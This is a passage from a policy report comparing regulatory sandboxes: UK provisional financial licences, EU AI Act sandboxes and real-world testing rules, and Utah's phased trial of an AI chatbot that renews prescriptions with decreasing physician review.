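The UK's planned provisional licences would also lift the limits in one step. HM Treasury planned a maximum length of 18 months, but the bill sets it at two years, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The Financial Services and Markets Bill 2026–27* (2026). The longer maximum may leave room for extensions. The bill had passed the House of Lords and was before the Commons in late November 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026).

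The FCA could cap the volume or value of a firm's business, and would monitor the firm more closely than a similar one with full authorization. Meanwhile, the firm could raise money, recruit senior managers and finish its systems. It would have to meet the threshold conditions only for the life of the licence, whereas a fully authorized firm must meet them indefinitely. So the firm's organization would develop in stages, much as a new bank's does during mobilisation, but the plan has no intermediate stages for increasing the number of customers. The FCA could add such stages, as it still has to work out the details.

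Products whose harm may appear only after the licence expires, such as pension advice, are unlikely to qualify. The FCA could also stop a firm from taking on business that would outlast its licence. That would avoid the Australian problem, where a lender makes a four-year loan just before its exemption ends. But the scheme would then produce no evidence about the products whose long-term effects are hardest to judge.

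The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority launched the Scale-up Unit to support growing firms that already have full authorization, so it does not fill the gap between a small test and unlimited growth. Each firm gets a dedicated contact who helps with regulatory processes, new products and rule changes. Six firms that both regulators supervise, including Zopa and OakNorth, joined in February 2026. Five that only the FCA supervises, including Zilch and ClearScore, followed in August, as Koopman reported in *Zilch, Clearscore among five UK scale-ups to get dedicated FCA support* (2026).

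The unit supports its members, and neither regulator has described membership as a way to cap a firm's growth or raise a cap in steps. Regular contact may help the FCA notice problems as a firm expands, but with 11 members, the unit can't follow every firm that leaves the sandbox.

### When permission runs out

In the sandbox, the restrictions stay until the firm applies to remove them and the FCA agrees, whereas a provisional licence would expire. The firm would then have to stop its regulated business and wind down any live products, in cooperation with the FCA. It could get an extension only if it had applied for full authorization in good time, had complied with the FCA's requests and was still waiting for a decision. The firm would therefore have to show that it is ready, while under the SANDBOX Act the director would have to find a reason not to renew.

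How much a closure hurts customers depends on the product. A money transfer firm can complete or refund the transfers in progress and close within days. The firm that guaranteed house sales could stop taking on customers, but it would still owe a sale or a loan to everyone who had already signed up. Closing an insurance start-up is easier if an established insurer has underwritten the policies, because that insurer still has to pay the claims. Closing also costs money, and a firm is most likely to close when it has run out. Firms would need wind-down plans for a provisional licence, and these would be more convincing if firms had to set aside the cash to carry them out.

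Some customers may discover a loss only after the firm has gone. The bill would generally bar complaints to the ombudsman made more than ten years after the event, although the FCA could define exceptions. It would also require the ombudsman to find that a firm acted fairly if it complied with the applicable FCA rules, according to Simmons & Simmons. Customers in a test would then depend more on the FCA having chosen the right terms, because the ombudsman would have less freedom to disagree.

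### Whether a trial makes refusal harder

A firm that asks for full authorization after a trial may have customers, staff and investors that it lacked when it first applied. This is partly intended, because HM Treasury hopes a provisional licence will let a firm prove its concept and so raise the money it needs for full authorization. Investors would commit money before the FCA's final decision, and could lose much of it if the FCA refused.

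A refusal would also take a service away from customers who may be happy with it. A regulator with a duty to protect consumers might hesitate to do that to 500 people, and would hesitate more with 50,000. Lifting restrictions gradually limits the harm from hidden defects, but each step adds customers who would suffer if the regulator later closed the firm.

Political pressure mostly favours approval. Koopman notes that the FCA has had a secondary objective to support growth and competitiveness since 2023, and several peers used the July debate to demand faster decisions. But the minister warned in that debate that if the government could only shorten deadlines, regulators might lower their standards or refuse more applications to meet them, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief.

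The pressure may be manageable. Investors know that a trial permission is limited and can hold back some of their money until the final decision. The FCA is also used to refusing firms, since it turns away most applicants to its sandbox, though a firm rejected when it applies has much less to lose than one rejected after a test. Without figures for refusals after a test, it is hard to tell how often the FCA refuses a firm that it has spent months helping.

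A regulator can make it easier to refuse a firm by agreeing the thresholds before the test, setting an expiry date and requiring the firm to keep enough money to close in an orderly way. It also helps to give the decision to someone who did not work on the test, as the FCA partly does.

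## AI sandboxes under the EU AI Act: supervised testing without a licence at the end

The EU AI Act does not license AI systems, and mostly leaves it to the companies that build them to show that they comply. A sandbox under the Act can therefore help a company prepare for the market, but it cannot be the first stage of an authorization. In the FCA's sandbox, by contrast, a start-up that finishes its test asks the FCA to widen its licence.

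### How a high-risk system reaches the market

The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts, or parts that keep such products safe. The rest are used for tasks listed in an annex to the Act, including selecting job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and deciding who gets public benefits.

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider, usually the company that developed it, must complete a conformity assessment showing that the system meets requirements on risk management, data quality, accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity, among others. For most of the listed uses, the provider does the assessment itself. For many products and some biometric systems, the system must also pass a check by a notified body, an independent testing organization, often a private company, that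 a national authority has designated. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the system.

Ahern notes that the EU took this procedure from product safety law instead of having a public authority evaluate and authorize each system. National market surveillance authorities mostly act after a system is on sale, when they can inspect it and order it off the market if it is unsafe.

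A start-up whose software ranks job applicants can assess the software itself, sign the declaration of conformity and sell to a thousand employers without a regulator's permission or review. But it may well want to know whether its assessment would pass an inspection. A sandbox can help with that, which makes it more like the FCA's individual guidance than like restricted authorization.

Harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, offer another way to get that certainty. Authorities presume that a system that follows one meets the matching requirements unless someone shows otherwise (a "presumption of conformity"). But according to the October 2026 version of the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard,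 on quality management. The start-up has no harmonised standard yet for how accurate its rankings must be.

The delay is one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

### Inside the sandbox

Article 57 of the Act describes a sandbox as a controlled environment for developing, training and testing innovative AI systems for a limited time before they go on the market. The provider and the national authority agree on a sandbox plan, which sets out the objectives, conditions, timetable and methods. The authority advises the provider on what the Act requires, helps it look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and examines whether the provider's measures against those risks work. If the project uses personal data, the data protection authority also takes part.

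The start-up might plan to spend nine months testing whether the software ranks women below men with the same experience. It could do much of this with old applications whose outcomes are known, which would put no current applicant at risk and require no trial permission. Much AI sandbox work is likely to be of this kind. Ahern expects it to consist mainly of building and trying out the risk management, quality control and documentation that the Act requires.

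The authority keeps its ordinary powers throughout. The provider has to reduce any significant risk that comes to light. If no effective remedy exists, the authority can suspend the testing or end the provider's participation, and it must inform the AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps enforce the Act. The authority has this power even if the provider has kept to the plan, whereas the American SANDBOX Act gives no such power over companies that keep to their agreements. The EU wording could still cause delay, because a provider can argue that one more fix would solve the problem.

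Authorities also may not fine a participant under the Act if it keeps to the plan and follows their guidance in good faith. Outside this protection, breaches of the high-risk rules can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. If another authority, such as the data protection authority, has supervised the project and given guidance, the participant is also protected from fines under the law that authority enforces.

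A participant in an EU sandbox can break the Act while following official advice and pay no fine. This protection goes further than the FCA's no-enforcement letter, which is only for tests that appear lawful. But the authority can order the participant to stop testing, and the participant remains liable for any damage to other people. For example, an applicant whom the software rejects because of her age can sue, whatever the sandbox plan allowed.

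Protection from fines under the Act will help the start-up little until December 2027, when the rules for recruitment software begin to apply. Protection from fines under data protection law may help more, because that law already applies and the software processes people's career histories.

The authority may use its existing legal discretion to support innovation, but it cannot waive the Act's requirements for participants during a test. Ahern lists the lack of a waiver among the reasons companies may stay away, along with worries about confidentiality.

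### Reusing personal data

Article 59 does allow participants something that might otherwise be unlawful. EU data protection law restricts the use of personal data for a purpose other than the one for which an organization collected it. A hospital that scanned patients in order to treat them may not be free to hand the scans to a company that wants to train a tumour detector. Inside a sandbox, the company can use such data if it meets a long list of conditions:

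- The system serves a substantial public interest in public safety or health, the environment, energy, transport and critical infrastructure, or public services.
- The company needs the data to meet the Act's high-risk requirements, and anonymous or synthetic data would not do.
- It keeps the data in a separate, protected environment and does not share any personal data created in the sandbox.
- The processing does not lead to decisions about the people in the data.
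- The company watches for high risks to those people and can stop the processing.
- It deletes the data when its participation ends or the retention period runs out.

The tumour detector could qualify, but software that ranks applicants for private employers probably could not, because recruitment is not on the list of public interests. This exception therefore gives some health and public service projects a good reason to join a sandbox, but it doesn't help most commercial projects.

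### Testing on real people

The Act's approval of real-world testing is its closest equivalent to a trial permission, and it does not require a sandbox. Once the high-risk rules apply, the start-up will break the law if it lets employers use its software on real applicants before the conformity assessment. It can still run a properly approved test before the assessment, because such a test does not count as putting the system into service.

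Inside a sandbox, the authority and the provider agree specific safeguards for such a test and include the testing plan in the sandbox plan. Article 60 sets the conditions for tests elsewhere:

- **Approval.** The market surveillance authority must approve a plan that covers the test's methods, place, duration and population. If it does not reply within 30 days, the provider may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence.
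- **Time.** The test may last only as long as it needs to, and at most six months. The provider can extend it by up to six months if it notifies the authority and explains why.
- **Consent.** Participants must give informed consent. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering for it, and can ask the provider to delete their data.
- **Oversight.** Suitably qualified people must oversee the test.
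- **Reversibility.** It must be possible to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.
- **Incidents.** The provider must report serious incidents. It must also remedy the problem immediately or else suspend or end the test.

Article 60 does not limit how many people can be involved in a test. The authority can negotiate a limit through the testing plan, much as the FCA does, but if it does not respond within 30 days, it accepts the number the provider proposed. Like the SANDBOX Act's rule on missed deadlines, this favours applicants most when officials are busy.

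In recruitment, an applicant may consent to a test because she fears that refusing will make her look uncooperative, even though the employer must not hold a refusal against her. If older applicants refuse more often, the provider will learn less from the test about how the software treats them. The Act waives consent only in law enforcement, when asking for it would make the test impossible. The test must then have no negative effect on the people concerned, and the provider must delete their data afterwards.

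The reversibility condition limits autonomy directly, but it does not require a person to approve each output beforehand. A system could in principle act alone as long as someone can undo what it does. A recruiter can disregard a ranking and return to the original applications, but little can be reversed once the employer has given somebody else the job. To meet the condition in substance, the employer would have to wait before making an offer, like an investment platform that holds a trade until an adviser has looked at it.

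Reversing a decision does not always reverse its effects. If software wrongly stops a family's housing benefit, the office can restore the payments with arrears the following month, but the family may already have missed its rent. The condition mentions only the system's outputs, so a careful authority would also ask how quickly someone would notice a mistake and what would happen to people in the meantime.

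### Wider testing since July 2026

Article 60 originally covered only the uses listed in the annex, such as recruitment and credit. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, extended the article to AI in many regulated products, including medical devices. Any other law on testing those products still applies, so a company with a new diagnostic device cannot use Article 60 to avoid the rules on clinical studies.

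The amendment also added Article 60a, for AI in products such as cars, trains and aircraft, which have their own safety laws. Each member state may decide whether to allow real-world tests of these systems outside a sandbox. If it allows them, it must adopt a framework for the tests and notify the Commission before putting the framework into practice. The provider and the authority must agree on a testing plan, so the authority's silence does not count as approval.

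National frameworks must include most of Article 60's conditions, among them the time limit, consent and expert oversight. They do not have to include reversibility, for the obvious practical reason that nobody can undo a collision. The EU-wide rules therefore do not require reversible decisions in tests of some of the most physically dangerous systems. The frameworks must still ensure a high level of protection for health and safety, and a member state could, for example, require a driver who can take over.

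Consent is also a weaker safeguard here, because passengers in a test car can agree to take part, but a pedestrian crossing in front of it has not agreed in any ordinary sense.

### The Commission's rules for running a sandbox

The Act leaves the details of running a sandbox to the European Commission, which published draft rules in December 2025 (*Commission Implementing Regulation*, 2025) and adopted the final version on 10 November 2026. Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), a page on a Norwegian site about EU law, reproduces the final version's preamble, which explains the rules' purpose.

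Under the draft, the recruitment start-up can apply if its software is not yet on the market or is about to change substantially. The authority must then consider, at a minimum, whether the start-up needs the sandbox, how much regulators could learn, how the project serves the public interest, how mature and economically viable it is, and how innovative the system is. It must decide within three months.

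Rejected applicants can appeal. According to the final preamble, the appeal procedure should let them put their case and see their file, and the authority has to give reasons. This is much better for applicants than the FCA's practice of closing weak applications without detailed feedback or an appeal, though it will take more of officials' time.

If it gets in, the start-up agrees a plan with the authority. The draft requires the plan to include an end date, objectives, a list of the legal requirements the project will examine and a description of risk safeguards. It sets no maximum length, but the duration should depend on the project's complexity and the authority's capacity. Either side can propose an extension until 30 days before the planned end, but both must agree. Authorities can suspend a project if the participant breaches the plan, if they find a significant risk that nobody can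 effectively reduce, or if the participant requests it and gives reasons.

Like the FCA's guidance, the draft does not require a plan to include a pass mark. The start-up could promise to investigate whether its software treats women fairly without saying beforehand how large a gap would be unacceptable, although an authority could still ask for a threshold.

The final preamble differs from the draft in several ways.

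| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final preamble, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for national sandboxes | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Common EU templates | Authorities take them into account | Authorities apply them, and adjust them only where strictly necessary |
| What counts as innovative | New technology or a new application | Also new ways to comply, protect rights or improve safety |
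| Fees for larger companies | Proportionate to costs | Up to the actual cost |
| Notified bodies | The Commission encourages parallel dialogue with them | They can take part if this does not compromise their later work |
| Evaluation of sandboxes | May be independent | An independent body may carry it out |

The broader idea of innovation could be the most useful change. A company with an ordinary ranking system but a much better way for recruiters to catch its mistakes can now present that safeguard as the innovation. Authorities would learn more from the safeguard than from another slightly more accurate ranking system.

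Small companies, including start-ups, get priority and normally pay nothing, although an authority can recover exceptional costs if it warned them beforehand. Under the draft, providers from outside the EU may also take part, but those without an office or branch there must pay a fee and appoint a representative whom the authorities can hold responsible.

### What a participant takes away

At the end, the participant can ask for written proof of the activities it successfully carried out. The authority also gives it an exit report on the results and lessons, within two months under the draft. The report covers the legal questions the project examined, how the parties resolved them, and any serious incidents.

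Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies must take both documents "positively into account" to speed up conformity assessment to a reasonable extent. Under the final preamble, leaving a sandbox neither approves the system for sale nor creates a presumption of conformity.

It is unclear how an authority should take a bad report positively into account, but a sensible reading is that an inspector should accept sound work from the sandbox without making the provider repeat it, and then draw whatever conclusion the results support. If the report records that the software ranked women lower, the inspector can hardly count that in the software's favour.

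The promise of faster assessment also matters much less to some participants than to others. A medical device company that has to satisfy a notified body may save months if that body accepts its test results. The recruitment start-up assesses its own software, so it isn't waiting for anyone else's approval. It would benefit mainly if an authority later investigated it, which it cannot predict.

Some official descriptions of the sandboxes overstate what the rules provide. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, states that oversight by the authorities "ensures regulatory compliance with the AI Act". A customer who read this could reasonably conclude that a system from a sandbox must be lawful, although the final rules are carefully worded to avoid that claim. Critics of the FCA's sandbox worry about this kind of borrowed credibility.

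Publication could correct such impressions. Under the draft, authorities publish an exit report only if the participant agrees, but they may publish key findings that are not confidential. They must also publish annual reports on their sandboxes. If they use these powers fully, outsiders will learn more about EU tests than they did about most of the FCA's. But follow-up after a project ends is voluntary in the draft, so the record may stop just as the system reaches large numbers of people.

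The start-up could test its software on 200 applicants, collect its exit report, assess itself and sell to employers who together receive a million applications a year. No official has to decide whether the system is ready for that wider use, unless a sectoral law requires it. The limits on the test would lapse when the test ended, without anyone deciding to lift them.

### The new deadline and the first sandboxes

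The Act originally required every member state to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2026. The amending regulation moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. It was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, less than a week before the old deadline (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Member states can meet the obligation by setting up a sandbox jointly.

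Under the old timetable, sandboxes were due on the day the high-risk rules for recruitment and the other listed uses began to apply, which was too late to help anyone prepare. They are now due on 2 August 2027, four months before those rules apply on 2 December. This is still tight, because a company that applied on the day of the deadline might not hear back until early November. A member state that waits until then to open its sandbox will mostly help makers of regulated products, who have until August 2028, and companies whose systems come later.

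Preparation has been difficult for the authorities too. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), published in April, pointed out that authorities had to design their sandboxes and train staff before the Commission had issued its rules. When the final rules appeared in November, the authorities had less than nine months left to prepare.

Spain started its sandbox early, and the experience led its national AI supervisor, AESIA, to publish guidelines in December 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Such guidelines can help companies that never take part, which partly answers the objection that a sandbox benefits only a chosen few. They show what officials learned about applying the Act, but not how often the tested systems made harmful mistakes.

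Germany's regulator similarly promises to share what it learns from sandboxes with all AI innovators. Ahern examined the preparations of all 27 member states in June 2025, found that they differed, and warned that this could lead to different interpretations of the Act.

The amendment also allows the AI Office to open an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises itself. These are mainly systems developed by the same company or group as the general-purpose model they run on, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The sandbox would usually cover an assistant from a company that trains its own language models. It would exclude AI in regulated products and critical infrastructure, and some systems used by banks, police forces, border authorities and courts.

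The AI Office's sandbox would be the closest of any under the Act to the companies that build the most capable AI agents, but the Office does not have to open it. If it does, small and medium-sized companies will get priority, which is slightly odd because few of them train general-purpose models.

### The Council recommendation

In December 2026 the member states agreed on common principles for sandboxes in all fields, including AI. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that the Council's recommendation sets minimum elements for a shared framework. The Council also asks governments to keep paperwork low for innovators and authorities, and calls for further EU initiatives to encourage sandbox use.

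In its recommendation, the Council envisages temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements inside a sandbox. The recommendation is not binding, so it cannot add such exemptions to the AI Act. Companies may join an AI sandbox expecting these exemptions, but every requirement of the Act still applies.

In *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, Divissenko (2026) describes the recommendation the Commission proposed in September 2026 as a quiet attempt at "bottom-up regulatory simplification", not just administrative coordination. If sandboxes in several countries showed that a requirement cost a great deal and protected nobody, the EU would have a better reason to change it than companies' complaints alone.

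*Testbed Europe* (2026), from the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, is less favourable about this kind of learning. It describes the AI Act as a space for perpetual experimentation and argues that this makes the Act a less stable environment. Companies have had to cope with changing dates, but the 2026 delays came from missing standards and late national preparations, and there is little sign so far that sandbox results have made the rules less stable. The concern would become more serious if national authorities drew different lessons from their tests and each began to apply its own.

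### Looking for the most lenient sandbox

Ahern and the European Parliamentary Research Service fear that providers will choose the least demanding sandbox, which Ahern calls "sandbox arbitrage". The Act makes this possible because a provider can apply outside its home country and participation has the same legal effects throughout the EU. The recruitment start-up could avoid a strict authority at home, find a more relaxed one abroad, and return with protection from fines and an exit report that every other authority must consider.

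Governments have some reason to accept this. Ahern observes that countries that move early hope to attract AI businesses and get their own companies to market sooner. A reputation for quick, friendly supervision would help with both, and any harm might fall mostly on people in other countries.

However, a lenient authority can offer only so much, because the exit report is not an approval. Inspectors in another country can still find that the software discriminates and order changes. Arbitrage is therefore most attractive to companies that want the label more than the advice. A start-up that wants to know whether its product complies has a reason to prefer expert officials, since easy questions in the sandbox will not help it if an inspector asks harder ones later.

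Accidental leniency seems at least as likely. The Parliament's researchers expect some authorities to have more resources than others, and an authority with two AI specialists will miss problems that a team of 20 would find, even if it means to be strict. Common templates will standardize the forms but won't supply the specialists. Joint sandboxes would help more, because small countries could share staff. It would also help if the annual reports showed how many problems each authority found and how many tests it suspended, since an authority that never finds a problem should be examined more closely.

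### Should a sandbox bring a presumption of conformity?

Regulators learn nothing from a sandbox that no company joins, and Ahern doubts that the present incentives are strong enough to attract participants. A participant spends months explaining its system to officials, some of whom may later supervise it, and then has to complete the same conformity assessment as a competitor that stayed out. A company that follows a harmonised standard instead of joining a sandbox gets a presumption of conformity without having to show an authority its unfinished product.

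Giving participants the same presumption would make sandboxes far more attractive. It would also fill a gap, since most of the standards do not exist yet. The evidence might be better in one respect, because officials have watched the system being tested in a sandbox, whereas a provider usually decides for itself whether it has followed a standard.

But a presumption could easily cover more than the test did. The start-up's project might examine accuracy and discrimination but not cybersecurity. A small test could also miss wrongful rejections. Even if it found none among 300 applicants, a true rate of 1% would still be plausible. And if the start-up later retrains the software on new data, the results may no longer apply to the product that employers buy.

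Competitors and critics can also examine a harmonised standard, whereas a presumption of conformity from a sandbox would rest on one company's project, which the public might see only in summary. The officials who had advised the company would be judging a system they had helped to shape. Companies would also be much more tempted to seek out a lenient authority, because its decision could shift the burden of proof in all 27 countries.

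A general presumption on exit therefore seems a mistake, but a narrow one might be worth trying. It would cover only the requirements for which the plan set a threshold, and only the version of the system that the authority saw. Another authority or a notified body would confirm the results, and the participant would have to agree to publish them. The start-up could then rely on its finding about discrimination without getting credit for untested cybersecurity.

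Even this would have a drawback. If the software later treated some applicants unfairly, an authority would have to rebut the presumption with evidence from thousands of real hiring decisions, and the start-up and its customers would hold most of that evidence. The presumption should therefore lapse if they don't hand over the records when the authority asks.

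## Trials in which AI systems act with less human review

Under the EU's AI Act, a system can leave a sandbox without any official deciding how much it may do alone. Utah is running a trial to decide this for a chatbot that questions patients who want to renew a prescription and recommends whether to renew it. At first, a physician must approve each renewal. If the trial goes well, physicians will check renewals only after the pharmacy has received them, and eventually only a sample.

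### What Utah's AI office can waive

The Utah legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement", which changes how an existing state rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office must work with the agency that regulates the industry to do this. Under the SANDBOX Act, by contrast, a White House office could overrule the responsible agency.

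Zach Boyd, the office's director, says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that companies from any industry can apply if current law forbids their product or is unclear about it. The relief lasts one to three years. Earlier agreements covered a mental health app that schools can offer to teenagers and software that helps diagnose dental conditions, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process as States Test AI Governance*.

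The company in the prescription trial is Doctronic, which runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with physicians. Although its contract with the state is titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), all the parties signed it in October 2025. The state announced the trial in January 2026.

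The contract gives Doctronic two kinds of relief. It allows the company's AI to authorize a pharmacist to renew a Utah resident's prescription, which is a trial permission in the full sense. The state's licensing division also promises not to act against the company for doing work that requires a licence, or against a physician whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber.

Utah can relax only its own law. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law doesn't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. The trial therefore depends partly on the agency not intervening, and the agency has not signed the contract.

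### What the AI decides

Suppose a patient takes amlodipine for high blood pressure and has no refills left. Under the contract, she would renew it as follows:

1. She proves her identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or its label.
2. The system checks her prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes her to a physician.
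3. It asks whether the drug is working and whether she has side effects, allergies, new illnesses or other medicines.
4. It renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or refers her to a physician.

The system may not start a new drug or change a dose. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. The patient can ask for a physician at any point. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician in person or by video.

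The AI therefore decides only whether a treatment should continue unchanged. The company calls this a lower-risk encounter, but the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in April that every refill calls for a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects and interactions. Without one, the board wrote, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Public Citizen (2026) makes a similar argument.

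Both descriptions can be true of different patients. A renewal is routine for someone whose health has not changed. The hard part is noticing a change, which sometimes even the patient doesn't know about.

### Which drugs are on the list

The contract lists 192 drugs, from vitamins to antidepressants and blood thinners. It excludes controlled substances, which include many addictive drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) adds that the list also excludes injectable drugs, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. Physicians and pharmacists reviewed the list for the state before the launch, and several more drugs were removed on their advice.

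The exclusion for laboratory monitoring still allows some drugs for which laboratory tests matter. The diabetes drug metformin is on the list, although the office noted in its memorandum that kidney tests are relevant to it. The list also includes chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug for which the office now wants a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill.

Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about several of the listed drugs after the launch. In response, the office proposed these changes:

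- **Flecainide**, which treats irregular heartbeats, should come off the list, along with similar drugs.
- **Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel**, which prevent blood clots but can cause bleeding, should require questions about bleeding before each refill. Any worrying answer should send the patient to a physician. The first refill should last only 30 days, and a physician should see the patient at about day 90.
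- **Prednisone**, a steroid, should require a physician's visit at day 60 and every three months after that if the patient takes it long term. The AI should never renew a short course.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists one drug as removed, presumably flecainide. Fierce Healthcare counted 191 drugs in August.

The trial's limits can evidently change when experts find a problem, which is an advantage over a fixed exemption. But the medical board complained that it heard of the agreement only after the system was live. The complaint seems justified, even though other clinicians had reviewed the list, because the board could have raised these concerns before any patient used the system.

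### From 250 patients to a sample

The contract divides the trial into three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Physician's review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Fortune (2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, and Fierce Healthcare describes phase two as a 10% sample, but the contract contains neither rule. Fortune's rule would make a considerable difference because the contract sorts the drugs into nine classes. Reviewing 250 renewals in each would mean 2,250 reviews before the AI acted alone in every class.

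Two hundred and fifty patients is a small sample for 192 drugs. If each patient renewed one prescription, each drug would come up about 1.3 times on average, but the most common drugs would probably come up dozens of times and some others never. Even if physicians found no dangerous renewals among the 250 patients, a true rate of 1.2% would still be plausible. The state could get better evidence by reducing review for one class of drugs at a time, as Fortune's version implies, starting with the drugs that would do the least harm if the AI made a mistake.

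The AI first gains real autonomy over renewals in phase two. A physician still reviews every case, but the patient may already have taken the pills by then. The review is more likely to prevent a second bad dose than the first, so its value depends on how soon it happens. The state requires it "soon after" the renewal, which is a vague deadline for a drug that can cause a haemorrhage.

In phase three, physicians could miss a rare mistake. Suppose the system makes 10,000 renewals a month and ten are dangerous. A random 5% sample has about a 40% chance of including any of the ten, and a 10% sample about a 65% chance. The physician would still have to recognize the mistake. By that stage, only the drug list and the length of each renewal effectively limit exposure, because the contract sets no maximum number of patients.

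### Who decides when to move on

In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials told the medical board that the system must show "consistent safety", in addition to reaching 250 patients, before phase two starts. The contract's measures for phase one are how often the AI approves a request, how often physicians agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. The contract sets no pass mark for any of them, so the trial's exit criteria are incomplete.

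However, the office can stop the trial by ending the contract at any time and for any reason, without proving a breach or giving the company 30 days to fix it. Doctronic must report every month, pass on complaints and any harm it learns of, and give the state a final report within 30 days of the trial's end. The contract does not provide for patients whose next renewal falls due after a closure, although a supply of up to 90 days would give most of them some time to find a physician.

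The initial term was 12 months from the contract's signing, and the company could ask for one extension of up to a year. In January 2026, one of the founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of Utah patients could use the system in its first year. In August, about ten months into the term, Fierce Healthcare found that the trial was still in phase one. The slow progress is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that the state has not moved the trial to the next phase merely to keep to a schedule.

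### What the first results show

In May the state published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare both report them as percentages. For every 100 requests, they work out roughly as follows:

- The AI recommended renewal in 72 cases and referred the other 28 to a physician.
- The first physician agreed with about 66 of the 72 renewals and wanted more information on the other six.
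- A second physician looked at those six and approved about four, leaving two that neither had approved.
- Physicians thought that about nine of the 28 referrals were unnecessary.

The state's headline figure is that either the first or second physician approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The first physician alone approved 91%. The second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the approval rate. If second physicians had also checked a sample of the approved renewals, they would probably have questioned some of those too. The 91% is the fairer figure for a single review, though the remaining 9% includes some requests for information that another physician considered unnecessary.

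According to the state's slides, clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with one another. That is a reasonable standard, since no system can agree with both of two physicians who disagree. But the reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If it never asked about a new symptom, two physicians could both agree with a wrong decision.

The reviewers in these results were also Doctronic's own physicians, though the office has since started an independent review. Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small, so the result is imprecise. If physicians had reviewed only 100 recommended renewals, for example, a 97% result would be consistent with a true rate from about 91% to 99%.

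The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a web page describing the trial after about three months, records no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its AI and physicians as minor to moderate risk at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office considers harm to ordinary users unlikely.

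The clean record is encouraging, but a physician had to authorize every renewal, so the record doesn't show what would have happened if the AI had acted alone. The office had only anecdotal evidence of benefits, such as praise for the system's round-the-clock availability and its use of several languages. It planned to measure most outcomes in later phases.

Doctronic may also change the system between phases. One founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because many referrals were overcautious. Fewer needless referrals would help patients, but a system that refers fewer cases may also approve more bad renewals. If the company retunes the system before phase two, physicians should first review the new version for long enough to find out whether it does.

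### Physicians' objections

Eleven of the medical board's 14 members signed the April letter, which asked the state to suspend the trial immediately. The state refused the next day. It argued that the trial already met the normal standard of care because a physician reviewed every refill. That is a good answer for phase one, but it does not address the board's larger worry about the later phases. The board only advises the department, so it could not force a suspension. Boyd has since set up a working group with the board.

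The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians and medical students, objects to later phases. It argues that agreement between the AI and its reviewers does not show that the AI is safe to use independently, and that an evaluation should also examine whether the AI misses important problems, wrongly refuses refills or serves some groups of patients worse than others. It also warns that physicians may trust a computer's recommendation too readily, a problem called automation bias. The college wants the medical board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows that they are safe.

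The college is right about agreement rates, and the state could test its concern without giving the AI any more autonomy. A physician who had not seen the AI's questions or recommendation could interview a few hundred of the same patients. Comparing the physician's decisions with the AI's would show what the AI had failed to ask, and automation bias could not affect the physician's judgement. These interviews would cost more than having a physician read the AI's summaries, but far less than discovering the omissions in phase three.

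Some of the evidence the college wants can come only from letting the AI act. For example, patients may answer differently when they know that no physician will read their answers. Phase two is a sensible way to find out, if it is limited to drugs for which catching an error a few days late does little harm.

### Access to medical records

A physician with a patient's full record can see recent blood tests, a hospital discharge or a new diagnosis. Doctronic's AI sees pharmacy records and whatever the patient tells it. In its May memorandum, the office considered whether to require access to medical records, and it identified three options:

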